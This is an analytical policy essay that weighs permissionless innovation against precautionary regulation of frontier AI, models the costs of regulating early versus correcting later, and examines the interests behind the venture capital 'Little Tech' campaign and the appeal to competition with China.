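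This is a good argument for most software, but it depends on conditions that Thierer's own examples happen to satisfy. He cites Thomas Edison, who claimed to have learned from 10,000 failed experiments with the light bulb. Each failure did little harm, and Edison noticed it at once, knew which design had failed, and could try another the next day. Thierer also cites Wilbur Wright, who told people in search of perfect safety to sit on a fence and watch the birds. The risk of death in Wright's experiments fell mostly on Wright himself.

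Trial and error works less well when errors are hard to detect or fall on people who never agreed to the trial. It doesn't work at all when nobody can recover from the first error. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made this last objection in 2002. He wrote that our approach to existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, "cannot be one of trial-and-error".

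### Sunstein's objection to strong precaution

Thierer presents the precautionary principle as the alternative to his default. The best-known criticism of that principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong versions, which demand proof of safety first, are "literally paralyzing" because regulation and inaction can both cause harm. If the principle applies to every risk, it forbids every option, including the status quo.

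For example, a new AI model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but it might also help researchers find a vaccine. A strong precautionary principle would stop the developer from releasing the model, because of the pathogen, and stop the government from blocking it, because of the vaccine. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives them an answer because they look at only one of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and they fix on a frightening outcome without asking how likely it is. Some also stand to gain from the result, such as European farmers who have invoked precaution against American competitors who grow genetically modified crops.

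The objection applies only to strong versions, and the official texts differ a lot. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This removes one excuse for delay but does not require anyone to prove safety. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. In an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Sunstein treats this reversal as a mark of the strong version.

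Thierer's 2022 essay quotes Wingspread as the classic formulation of the precautionary principle but omits the sentence about the burden of proof. The sentence he does quote lets governments act before scientists have fully established cause and effect. He then concludes that almost all varieties of the principle treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent", which is a fair description of the omitted sentence but a poor one of the Rio text.

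Sunstein's reasoning also counts against Thierer's position. If inaction carries risks, a legislature that waits has chosen a policy that can be expected to harm some people. Requiring only advocates of regulation to prove their case ignores those people, much as strong precaution ignores the people a blocked invention would have helped. Thierer could reply that some default is unavoidable when evidence is missing, and that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. I think that is a reasonable starting point, but a default based on past technologies gives little guidance about one that is unlike them.

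Sunstein thinks governments should take unlikely disasters seriously. He accepts large spending against terrorism even if any particular attack is unlikely. He also points to a collection of case studies in which governments acted too slowly, including on asbestos and on DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors once prescribed to pregnant women. In these cases the authorities allowed a product first and corrected the problem too late for many people.

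Sunstein's later work supports special treatment for the worst risks. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that when regulators face an irreversible harm and don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays a small sum now for the right to make a larger purchase later. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports precautions against worst cases, partly because people sometimes underrate catastrophic losses and politicians put off measures with immediate costs and distant benefits. So Thierer can cite Sunstein against strong precaution in general, but not against precaution for catastrophes.

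### How Thierer words the exception

Thierer also has an exception for such cases. Its wording has changed across the two editions of his book, the 2022 essay, and his policy study for the R Street Institute, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023).

| Year | Harms that may justify advance restrictions | Examples he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | "extreme in character", with a direct threat to physical well-being | Some health and safety measures |
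| 2016 | "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic"; an accompanying table adds "highly probable" | Uranium and bazookas |
| 2022 | "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb" | Autonomous weapons; perhaps some algorithmic profiling by police |
| 2023 | "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" | Autonomous weapons |

The 2023 wording describes one kind of weapon, not a general test, so the missing words may not mean that Thierer changed his mind. The "or" in the 2022 wording is harder to explain, because in 2016 he wrote of worst cases that "meet those criteria", which suggests that a harm must have every property on the list. If one property were enough, a government could restrict anything that was highly probable to cause a trivial harm, which Thierer clearly does not want. The sensible reading is that the properties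 should be considered together and that he has never said how many a harm needs.

AI catastrophes meet some of the criteria but not others. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but few people would call it highly probable in any given year, and nobody can say whether it is immediate.

"Highly probable" is the hardest criterion to defend. As Sunstein points out, people buy smoke alarms and wear seat belts even though they don't expect a fire or a crash. Thierer's own example of uranium also fails the test, because any particular buyer is very unlikely to build a bomb with it. Governments restrict uranium anyway because the damage would be enormous if one buyer did.

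The requirement that a harm be "immediate" is easier to defend. If a danger is decades away, people will know more about it later and may have better ways to respond. But this assumes they will still be able to respond once the danger is close. For some technologies they might not be, and requiring immediacy would then delay action until it was useless.

For policy, whether a harm counts as irreversible should depend on how much of the total loss people can still prevent once they have seen the problem. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. A fatal car crash is irreversible for the victim, but the manufacturer can find the faulty part and prevent later crashes, which is why trial and error works tolerably well for cars.

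Even a harm that meets the criteria does not automatically lead to a strict rule. In 2016 Thierer wrote that such a harm could require "at least a light version" of precaution, which he also called an anti-catastrophe principle. Officials should still compare costs and benefits, consider whether intervening would create new dangers, and look for alternatives to regulation.

### How he applies it to frontier AI

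In 2022 Thierer thought that autonomous weapons met his test but that the vast majority of AI did not. He wrote that most AI products are nothing like a hand grenade or a ticking bomb. The frontier laws are consistent with that view, since they exempt the vast majority of AI products.

His 2023 study comes closer to the question. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and the more capable systems that Bostrom calls superintelligent. Thierer reports Bostrom's objection to trial and error and replies that even if the objection defeats the permissionless default, precaution does not automatically replace it. He adds that Bostrom considers it unrealistic to halt invention everywhere. Bostrom instead proposed slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

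Thierer argues that controls on superintelligence would not work, but he never quite argues that superintelligence would fail his test. He says countries will not agree to pause while their rivals advance. He also thinks data and computing power are harder to control than uranium, which is rare and has few uses, because they are everywhere and have endless legitimate uses. The "quicksilver nature" of digital code, he writes, complicates any attempt to control it. He prefers constant communication between governments, along with professional norms and "soft law", meaning informal standards that no court enforces.

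Parts of this argument are outdated. To show that controls would be hard, he cites a 2016 article claiming that researchers can do AI work at home on ordinary consumer hardware. That is true of some AI work, but no one trains a model with 10^26 operations that way. He was also arguing against a global ban or a worldwide regulator. A state law that requires a few large companies to publish a safety framework does not depend on China's agreement, although China's absence limits how much the law can improve safety.

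The point about code creates a larger problem for him, because it is also a reason to doubt the ex post remedies he prefers to ex ante rules. If software is so hard to contain that governments cannot control it in advance, they will find it at least as hard to control after millions of people have copied it.

### A rule for choosing between acting first and waiting

A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that a technology has a probability p of causing a loss L. If the government waits and responds once the problem appears, the response avoids a share r of the loss. If the government acts first, it avoids a share e but incurs a cost C. That cost includes both what companies spend on compliance and the value of the inventions that the rule prevents. The expected cost of each policy is:

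waiting = p × L × (1 − r)

acting first = p × L × (1 − e) + C

Subtracting one from the other shows that acting first is better when:

p × L × (e − r) > C

In an invented example, a harm has a 1 percent probability and would cause a $100 billion loss, so the expected loss without any response is $1 billion. Acting first avoids 80 percent of the loss and costs $300 million.

| Share avoided by waiting and correcting (r) | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting first | Better policy |
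|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $300 million | $500 million | Waiting |
| 0.5 | $500 million | $500 million | Tie |
| 0 | $1 billion | $500 million | Acting first |

When r is 0.7, acting first prevents only $100 million more in expected losses than waiting does, which doesn't justify a cost of $300 million. When r is 0, it prevents $800 million more, which does. The probability of disaster is the same in every row. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous a technology is and still disagree about the law, because only one of them thinks mistakes will be fixable.

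The other numbers matter too. If C were $1 billion, waiting would be better even with r at zero. Thierer's argument about opportunity cost amounts to a claim that C is much larger than it looks, and his doubts about global controls amount to a claim that e is small. Both could be right for a particular bill. But C should be fairly small for a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents they already write, and in that case r decides most of the argument. (Such a law may also have a small e, which is the better objection to it.)

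The calculation treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, but Sunstein would give the catastrophe extra weight. Winter and Bullock discuss scholars who treat human extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of advanced AI might be equally unbounded, since it could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both the loss and the benefits are infinite, the calculation gives no answer.

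### How much people could fix afterwards

The value of r depends heavily on whether the loss arrives gradually. If the $100 billion consists of a hundred cyberattacks that do $1 billion of damage each, and companies and the police find a way to stop them after the thirtieth, they prevent the other seventy and r is 0.7. If one attack does all the damage in an afternoon, r is zero, however quickly everyone responds afterwards.

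A company that runs a model on its own servers can patch it, block a customer or withdraw the model completely. For a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, r is probably high if somebody notices the pattern. Withdrawing the model helps less if a customer has already obtained instructions for a weapon. It also comes too late for damage that a model does before release, as happened during some companies' tests in 2026.

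Open-weight models are much harder to correct because nobody can recall the copies. The same is largely true of a closed model whose weights have been stolen. People can still reduce the harm by strengthening their defences, such as by fixing the software that the model has learned to attack. So r is not necessarily zero, but it depends on what potential victims do, because the developer no longer controls the model.

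Publishing weights can still be acceptable. A weak model can do little damage, so p × L is small and the value of r hardly matters. C is also high for restrictions, because many startups build on open models. The argument for acting first applies to a model that is both dangerous and impossible to recall, and someone has to test a model before publication to find out whether it is dangerous.

The timing of a response can matter as much as its quality. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that identified thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers. They think a company could probably have legally released a similarly capable model to the public without warning, and that this might have caused significant harm. If software makers get a warning, they can repair the flaws before attackers have the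 model, whereas the same repairs a month after release would prevent much less damage.

Thierer's 2022 essay lists the remedies that would apply after the fact, including lawsuits, consumer protection law and some agencies' power to recall products. Recalls work for cars because owners want working brakes, but a person who downloaded a model to misuse it will not return it.

Lawsuits have a different weakness, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $20 billion causes $100 billion of damage and has no insurance, its victims can recover at most a fifth of their losses. Compensation also only shifts a loss from the victims to the company, and it can't do even that for people who have died.

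The better argument for liability is that it makes companies careful beforehand. A company that expects to pay for the damage will try to prevent it, and nobody in government has to specify how. But the limit on what it can pay weakens this incentive too. With a 1 percent chance of disaster, the company's expected loss is $200 million, while society's is $1 billion. A precaution that costs $300 million and reduces the probability of disaster by 80 percent would save society $800 million in expected losses but save the company only $160 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

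The largest AI developers could pay well over $20 billion, so the gap is smaller for them. A government could also require insurance, but that too would be a duty imposed before any harm occurs. Liability seems a reasonable substitute for advance rules when the worst plausible accident would cost less than the company is worth, but it is a bad one for the mass-casualty events that the frontier laws mainly address.

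### Early rules are hard to reverse too

The calculation so far assumes that a government can drop a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, but often it can't. In his 2022 essay, Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that agencies had never updated 68 percent of US federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. An unchanged rule isn't necessarily a bad one, so these figures don't show how many rules are obsolete. They do suggest that a legislature shouldn't count on anyone to fix or repeal a bad rule later.

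Suppose the $300 million is the cost of the rule for one year, and everyone learns after a year that the danger was imaginary. If companies whose business depends on the rule keep it in force for another nine years, the total cost is $3 billion. That is far more than the $800 million that made acting first look attractive, even with r at zero.

The general problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar who described it in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time they do, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology and change is expensive. Opponents of early rules tend to emphasise how little governments know at first, and supporters tend to emphasise how much control they lose later. Collingridge argued that both problems are real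 and that solving one makes the other worse.

Winter and Bullock give an example of how little lawmakers can know early on. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock think the government's hands-off approach to the internet in the same period looks better in hindsight.

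Their other example is SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, R1. The final training run for R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would already have been out of date, and that the legislature would have needed to pass a new bill to change it. The comparison is a little unfair, because a final training run is only part of what a model costs to develop. And if the threshold was obsolete, the law would have covered too few models, which would have been a failure of safety policy but would not have put any startups out of business.

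Advocates of early rules can reduce the risk that those rules become hard to change. A law can expire after five years unless the legislature renews it, or it can let an agency update its definitions. Under the second method, an exempt startup has to trust officials not to change the definitions to include it later.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose a policy between Thierer's default and strict advance regulation. They argue that governments should avoid heavy rules on AI for now but spend a lot on their ability to make good ones later. They call this "radical optionality", and it closely resembles Sunstein's advice to buy an option. They assume a real possibility of "transformative AI", which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years. They do not defend this assumption in the essay, and a reader who rejects it has less reason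 to support the spending.

They address Thierer by name, arguing that support for permissionless innovation in AI usually depends, at least tacitly, on the belief that AI will not become very powerful. Even people who regret the overregulation of nuclear power stations do not want a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI gains comparable military importance, governments will regulate it regardless of anyone's principles, and a government that has learned nothing beforehand will probably do it harshly and badly. This argument should interest Thierer's supporters, because it implies that waiting unprepared could eventually lead to more regulation. It is still a prediction about politics, and a government with more staff and information might also find more things to regulate.

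The preparations include reports to a federal agency, public safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and government testing of models. Winter and Bullock think governments must start before the danger is obvious, because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. They call the burden on companies negligible. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. They concede audits would cost somewhat more.

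The proposal is meant to raise r in the formula. With the earlier numbers, if an unprepared government could avoid 30 percent of the loss after the fact, waiting would have an expected cost of $700 million, against $500 million for acting first. If $50 million of preparation raised r to 0.6, the expected cost of waiting would fall to $400 million. Including the preparation, the total would be $450 million, which is less than the cost of either acting first or waiting unprepared. But if the same money raised r only to 0.5, the total would be $550 million, and acting first would still be cheaper.

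The argument therefore depends on whether preparation makes a late response more effective. For harms that build up over months, it probably does, since an informed agency will notice them sooner and know whom to call. For a sudden harm from a model whose weights have been published, preparation may help very little, because even a well-staffed and well-informed agency can't recall the weights.

Winter and Bullock offer a partial solution, the "if-then" rule. The legislature writes a duty now that takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs, so companies pay most of the cost only if the danger turns out to be real. For a sudden catastrophe, the trigger has to come before the first accident, so in practice it would have to be a test result, for example that a model can guide a novice through most of the steps to a biological weapon. Thierer's criteria do not settle whether such a result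 is evidence of concrete harm or another hypothetical worst case.

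## What "Little Tech" means and who speaks for it

The Little Tech argument is entirely about the size of AI developers, which has little to do with whether anyone can undo their mistakes. Its main sponsors are investors, whereas Thierer is a policy scholar. It therefore matters which companies these investors mean and what they stand to gain.

### How the term entered AI policy

Andreessen and Horowitz call Little Tech "our term for tech startups", but Y Combinator used it earlier. Garry Tan, its chief executive, said it in a public interview in Washington on 22 May 2024, about six weeks before a16z published *The Little Tech Agenda* on 5 July. He recalled members of Congress telling him they met plenty of people who talked about technology but "no little tech" (transcript in The Economic Club of Washington, D.C., *Executive Conversation*, 2024). On 3 June, Tan wrote in *Why YC went to DC*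 (2024) that he had gone to Washington to "be the voice of little tech", mostly on AI. Later that month, more than 140 founders signed a Y Combinator letter against SB 1047, and Politico put "Little Tech" in its headline, which Geek News Central repeats in *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento*.

Smaller companies were complaining about Big Tech before the phrase "Little Tech" came into use. Axios' *Small tech firms with Big Tech gripes* (2020) previewed a hearing at which executives of smaller companies would describe how Big Tech companies treated them. One of them, the founder of the phone grip maker PopSockets, said Amazon could dictate terms because its young partners had no alternative.

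Those executives wanted protection from Big Tech, and so did Y Combinator. In 2023 it hosted an on-stage talk with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden (Y Combinator, *FTC Chair Lina Khan on AI regulation, startup acquisitions, and more*, 2023). When she returned in July 2024, she praised Tan as "a fierce advocate for little tech companies" (Khan, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, 2024). Tan also warned against AI laws that would restrict open models, but much of what he wanted in 2024 was government action against large companies, as Cerf did when he talked about permissionless innovation.

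### The Agenda's argument

Andreessen and Horowitz begin by saying that the United States led the twentieth century in technology, wealth and military strength, and that startups have always been the "vanguard" of its technology. They support the claim about startups with a list of names from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla. A list of successes can't show how often startups lead, and the Agenda itself says that universities, government and corporate laboratories all played key roles. Dash (2025) goes much further in *Founders Over Funders*, attributing the vast majority of new technology to academia, the public sector and research organisations outside the startup world.

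One of Tan's own examples suggests a position between these two. He told the Economic Club that self-driving cars were more or less a research project inside Google when the founder of Cruise, a Y Combinator company, set out to sell a $10,000 kit for converting an Audi. If startups commonly try to turn this kind of research into products, they are worth protecting even though most inventions begin elsewhere.

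The Agenda next claims that successful startups turn into incumbents and then seek laws that keep new startups out. It says this has produced monopolies and cartels "in market after market" but doesn't work through an example. It later calls high prices in education, health care and housing "sure signs of regulatory capture". They could be, but prices rise for other reasons too, and the people who lobby against new housing are often homeowners who don't want construction next door.

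In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, an a16z podcast from September 2025, Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, and Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, offer better evidence on AI than the Agenda did. Perault recalls that a handful of companies negotiated voluntary commitments with the White House on how to build frontier AI, while every other developer and all future startups were absent. He adds that some people in industry proposed a licence for frontier models. This shows that incumbents helped shape the rules early, but not that they meant to exclude anyone. Perault himself suggests that technology companies wanted to look responsible this time, after years under attack for the harms of social media.

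Andreessen and Horowitz then claim that capture leads to stagnation, citing slower productivity growth now than before the 1970s. Growth has broadly slowed, but the slowdown began about half a century before the policies they complain of. It also covers most of the period in which venture capital grew into a large industry and internet companies were lightly regulated. Slow productivity growth is no better evidence against regulators than against venture capitalists, and I doubt it is much evidence against either.

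Last comes a list of ways in which the government has become hostile to startups:

- investigations and prosecutions in the blockchain industry
- similar treatment of AI, which agencies were supposedly beginning
- pressure on banks to drop startups as customers
- blocked acquisitions
- defence and intelligence purchasing that favours incumbents
- a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning gains on assets that the owner hasn't sold yet

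The Agenda gives no case or figure for any of these complaints, and it names no agency or rule in the one about AI. Only the complaint about purchasing clearly describes a favour to incumbents, so most of the list has little to do with the capture theory that comes before it. The objection to a tax on unrealised gains, for example, doesn't depend on Google having asked for the tax. Andreessen and Horowitz partly concede this, because they attribute some of the hostility to inertia and to startups' absence from Washington.

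The theory that incumbents use laws against newcomers gives a reason to oppose those laws, but not a law that applies only to incumbents. To oppose that kind of law too, the theory's advocates need a further premise, which Perault supplies in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. He says that when a bill's sponsors promise it will cover only five or ten or fifteen companies, they describe "the thing we fear most". He thinks such a law accepts a concentrated market and then helps to create one, whereas a16z wants a founder with five or ten engineers to be able to aim for the frontier.

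### Which companies count

On the a16z podcast, McCune illustrates the main idea by contrasting five people in a garage with a trillion-dollar company that has a compliance team of a thousand. Hardly anyone would want the same rules for both, but nearly every company that an AI law might affect falls somewhere between them, and the $500 million revenue threshold in some frontier AI laws is far from either.

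The Agenda sets no limit on a startup's age, revenue, staff or value. Asked for a definition in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), Perault described a range from a founder and one engineer to later-stage companies that may already have mature legal and policy teams. He distinguished all of them from Facebook, his former employer, which had hundreds of policy staff by the time he left. Tan told The Economic Club of Washington, D.C. that 5 to 10 percent of Y Combinator's companies end up worth at least a billion dollars, and he named Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash among its successes.

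So the term describes a company's position relative to Google or Microsoft. A business worth $20 billion, with 300 employees and its own lawyers, can be Little Tech in this sense. It may have good objections to a bill, but McCune's objection on behalf of the people in the garage, who have nobody to read the bill for them, doesn't apply to it. Nor will that objection apply to Perault's ten engineers if they reach the frontier, because by then they will have raised the money for a frontier training run, which costs far more than a lawyer.

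### Ties to Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, a Big Tech incumbent. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) still described him as a director at the end of June 2026. A director owes a duty to the company. While this creates no conflict over a bill that would burden Meta and startups alike, it does over a law that would make Meta open its platforms to smaller rivals, since that could help many companies in a16z's portfolio at Meta's expense. The Agenda doesn't propose such a law. That may have nothing to do with Andreessen's seat, but readers would want to know about the seat, and the Agenda doesn't mention it.

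Four months after the Agenda appeared, a16z issued a joint policy statement with Microsoft. *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that Little Tech and Big Tech can work together. Andreessen and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also signed it. The signatories wanted regulation only where its benefits outweigh its costs, and with a focus on people who misuse AI. They also asked for protection of open-source models and for a "right to learn", under which copyright law would not stop developers from training AI on published work. The statement was still on a16z's website in August 2026.

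The statement doesn't mention antitrust enforcement. It praises the computing infrastructure that "only a Big Tech company" of Microsoft's size can afford, and offers this to startups as a platform to build on. Startups need computing power, and many would rather rent it from Microsoft than go without. But the statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that incumbents seek regulation and startups resist it, because in November 2024 one of the largest incumbents and the main sponsor of Little Tech wanted much the same AI policy. Perault told The Cognitive Revolution that Big Tech's interests sometimes match a16z's and sometimes don't.

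Tan told The Economic Club of Washington, D.C. that OpenAI was a "YC spin out", that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once held Tan's own job, and that Y Combinator alumni had started Anthropic. Neither the Agenda nor Tan's 2024 post says whether its sponsor currently holds OpenAI shares, and a shared history does not establish that it does. The common claim that Y Combinator and a16z are both shareholders should therefore count as unconfirmed, as should any figure for the size of their stakes.

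A stake in OpenAI could also give an investor reason to support or oppose regulation, depending on the law. The investor would gain from a licensing law that shut out OpenAI's competitors, so campaigning against licences would work against that part of its portfolio. But it would lose from a law that put costs on OpenAI and exempted everyone smaller. Concern for startups is a weak reason to oppose the second kind of law, so an investor's opposition to it would deserve the most suspicion of being motivated by the shareholding.

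### Blocked mergers and open platforms

The two sponsors disagree about antitrust. Andreessen and Horowitz accuse regulators of "punitively blocking" big companies from buying startups. Tan asked for "forceful remedies" against big companies. He wanted the government to require the largest firms to make their products work with those of other companies, and to stop them from ranking their own services above competitors'. He also supported the FTC's ban on contracts that prevent employees from joining a rival.

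He made the case at more length to a Senate antitrust subcommittee in April 2025. *Testimony of Garry Tan* (Tan, 2025) describes a Y Combinator startup that could detect deepfake fraud, such as a fake phone call to an elderly parent. The dominant platforms refused it access to their APIs, the interfaces that let one program use another, and it had to change its business. Another Y Combinator company, Beeper, tried to let people exchange messages across different phone systems until Apple's restrictions effectively blocked it. Tan argued that Google had been able to grow because the government's antitrust case restrained Microsoft. He asked Congress for new laws and stricter enforcement of existing ones.

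A law that requires every dominant platform to open its APIs is an ex ante rule. Tan supports it because the startup would otherwise need Apple's permission. Cerf reasoned the same way about broadband companies. Thierer's default would leave Apple free to design its messaging service as it likes. So Y Combinator, one of the two organisations that made "Little Tech" famous, wants quite a lot of advance regulation, provided that it applies to dominant platforms and not to startups.

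Y Combinator then argued, in a filing in the government's antitrust case over Google's search business, that Google had frozen the market for more than a decade. According to Tech Economy, Tan said afterwards that he loved Google but wanted "little tech to succeed, too", and that regulators should be ready to break off parts of the company if it failed to reform within five years. Y Combinator also held a Little Tech Competition Summit in Washington the day after Tan's Senate testimony. Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* lists Khan and her Republican successor at the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, among the headliners.

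The a16z position on mergers has some merit, because investors in a startup usually get their money back when it goes public or a larger company buys it. Y Combinator also profits from such acquisitions, and Tan told the Economic Club about one of them, Thomson Reuters' purchase of the AI company Casetext.

Suppose an incumbent offers $600 million for a startup that has a 10 percent chance of becoming a $5 billion rival and will otherwise fail. The startup's expected value if it stays independent is $500 million, so its investors should sell. The public then loses a 10 percent chance of a serious competitor, without compensation. But if regulators block every such sale, investors will pay less for shares in the next startup, and some startups will never get funded. Which effect is larger depends on the industry. The Agenda mentions only the harm to startups from blocked sales. That complaint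 is in tension with its warning that incumbents want to strangle young competitors, because an incumbent can also eliminate a competitor by buying it.

### The criticism and a16z's reply

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, responded to the Agenda within a week in Tech Policy Press. *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) calls it a venture capitalist's wish list. Karpf argues that a16z wants light rules for crypto and AI because it has invested in both, wants government contracts because its companies sell to the government, and opposes Big Tech only where Big Tech competes with its portfolio.

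This explains the Agenda's list of grievances better than the Agenda does. A tax on unrealised gains and a blocked merger have little in common for a five-person company, but both reduce a venture fund's returns. Karpf goes too far when he says that a16z is fighting an FTC that prevents "outright fraud", since the Agenda never objects to fraud law. He also wrongly predicted that the term would fail to stick and that a16z would need a new one before 2026. The firm went on to use it even in its submissions to the federal government, as its own summaries show.

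Mike Masnick, who founded Techdirt, thinks the real motive was access. He quotes a July 2024 podcast in which Andreessen and Horowitz explain their support for Donald Trump and complain at length that President Biden would not meet them. Trump had hosted them for a three-hour dinner. Masnick may be right about the two men, but his argument doesn't settle whether startups had anyone to speak for them.

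McCune recalls that when he started lobbying for a16z, big institutions had been working in Washington and the state capitals for years, but no one specifically represented small builders. Perault says the Agenda made him notice an "empty seat" in policy meetings, where people added one disclosure duty after another without asking how a tiny company would cope. Many of the companies a16z invests in have no general counsel or policy staff. a16z's *Inside Little Tech* adds that teams of two or three people rarely have time to fly to Sacramento or hire a lobbyist.

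This is a persuasive explanation of why founders are missing, and it matches what Tan says he heard in Congress. It exaggerates the history, since the small companies did get a hearing in 2020, although it was about how the biggest technology companies treated them. It also doesn't show that an investor is the right person to represent founders. A startup that builds on another company's model might welcome a published safety report on that model, or a rule against sudden changes in its price, while a fund that owns shares in the model's developer could reasonably want neither.

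McCune says he tells lawmakers that his firm's interests match the country's, and acknowledges that this comes across as "pitching my book", an investor's phrase for talking up what he already owns. Perault's defence is that a16z wants AI to be safe because its funds last ten years and would lose money if AI products hurt people and the public turned against the products.

That is true of harms that customers notice and blame on the industry within ten years. It is less true of rare disasters. If a fund puts $10 million into a company that might return $1 billion, and the company instead causes $5 billion of damage, the fund normally loses only its $10 million. Perault says that most of the companies his firm invests in fail. In venture capital, a few large successes generally have to pay for the rest. An investor who can lose only the stake has good reason to prefer bold companies to careful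 ones.

### Weighing an interested argument

None of this makes a16z wrong. A landlord who testifies against rent control may be protecting his income, but he may also be right that it reduces the supply of housing, and an economist can check that without knowing who said it. Similarly, if Perault says a bill requires an annual audit of a company with four employees, anyone can check by reading the bill, regardless of who pays him.

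A speaker's interest becomes relevant when listeners have to take his word. Outsiders often can't test a firm's claim that founders will leave California, or that a rule would have stopped an investment, and they should discount it because the firm gains from being believed. They should also ask what the speaker left out. Perault told the Technology Policy Institute that everybody claims to want evidence-based policy, and that what matters is being able to find evidence for the policies one favours. Advocates do work this way, so their evidence can be accurate and still mislead.

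The same standard applies to people who want AI regulation. McCune blames much of the fear of AI on effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. He says this money influenced think tanks in Washington for ten years before a16z arrived. If he is right, that is a reason to check a think tank's claims about biological weapons before relying on them, but it isn't evidence of whether a model can help make such weapons.

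### The appeal to China

The Agenda's main theme is American supremacy, but it mentions China only once, as a hostile power against which the government should help American technology companies. People at the firm have since given the rivalry much more prominence. McCune argues on the a16z podcast that the federal nuclear regulator allowed only two or three new power plants in fifty years, and that if the United States had treated AI the same way, "We lose to China." Perault says that a law that slows model development also prevents the creation of companies that could compete with DeepSeek.

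The argument works only if AI leadership matters for national security and regulation would slow American developers enough to put that leadership at risk. Neither premise is about startups. Axios reported in 2020 that the technology giants were using the rivalry with China to defend their size, arguing that only companies as large as theirs could compete. Someone convinced by the threat could just as well conclude that the government should help Google and Microsoft grow.

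In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules cause serious delay, and winning adds more to security than careless deployment takes away.

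Abiri's best evidence is against the idea of a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the top American model's advantage over the top Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. This happened even though the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity for AI, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri thinks leads disappear because methods get cheaper, developers publish their models, and researchers change jobs.

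These numbers probably overstate how far China had caught up. When the best models from both countries get nearly every exam question right, the gap has to be small, even if one of them is much better at harder work. They also end in early 2025, and a lead that shrank in thirteen months can grow again. Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. He says himself that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, and a car company that learns to build cleaner engines may not tell us much about an AI laboratory. (An American reader might also distrust a professor at a Chinese university. But the figures on the gap come from Stanford University's AI Index, so the remedy is again to check them.)

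Supporters of a16z could argue that the rapid catching up Abiri finds makes delay more dangerous, because if the American lead is only a few months, a delay of a few months is enough to lose it. They could add that capability is only part of the race. McCune wants American AI to be the most "foundational" in the world, and if foreign companies build their products on American models, they may keep using them after Chinese models become equally good. Abiri lists this among his opponents' reasons for expecting a lasting lead, but his figures on test scores don't address it. He also accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if a single year of superiority brought a decisive advantage.

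The strength of this reply depends on how long the delay is and whether it recurs. If American developers had a six-month lead, a one-time delay of three months would halve it. A permanent 20 percent slowdown would shrink the lead by 2.4 months every year and eliminate it in two and a half years. A rule that occupied a few employees for a week would make no visible difference. McCune's comparison with nuclear power assumes something even worse than the permanent slowdown, but the frontier laws states have enacted don't include a nuclear-style licence. To use the China argument against those laws, a16z would need to estimate how many weeks of delay they cause, and neither the Agenda nor the podcast does so.

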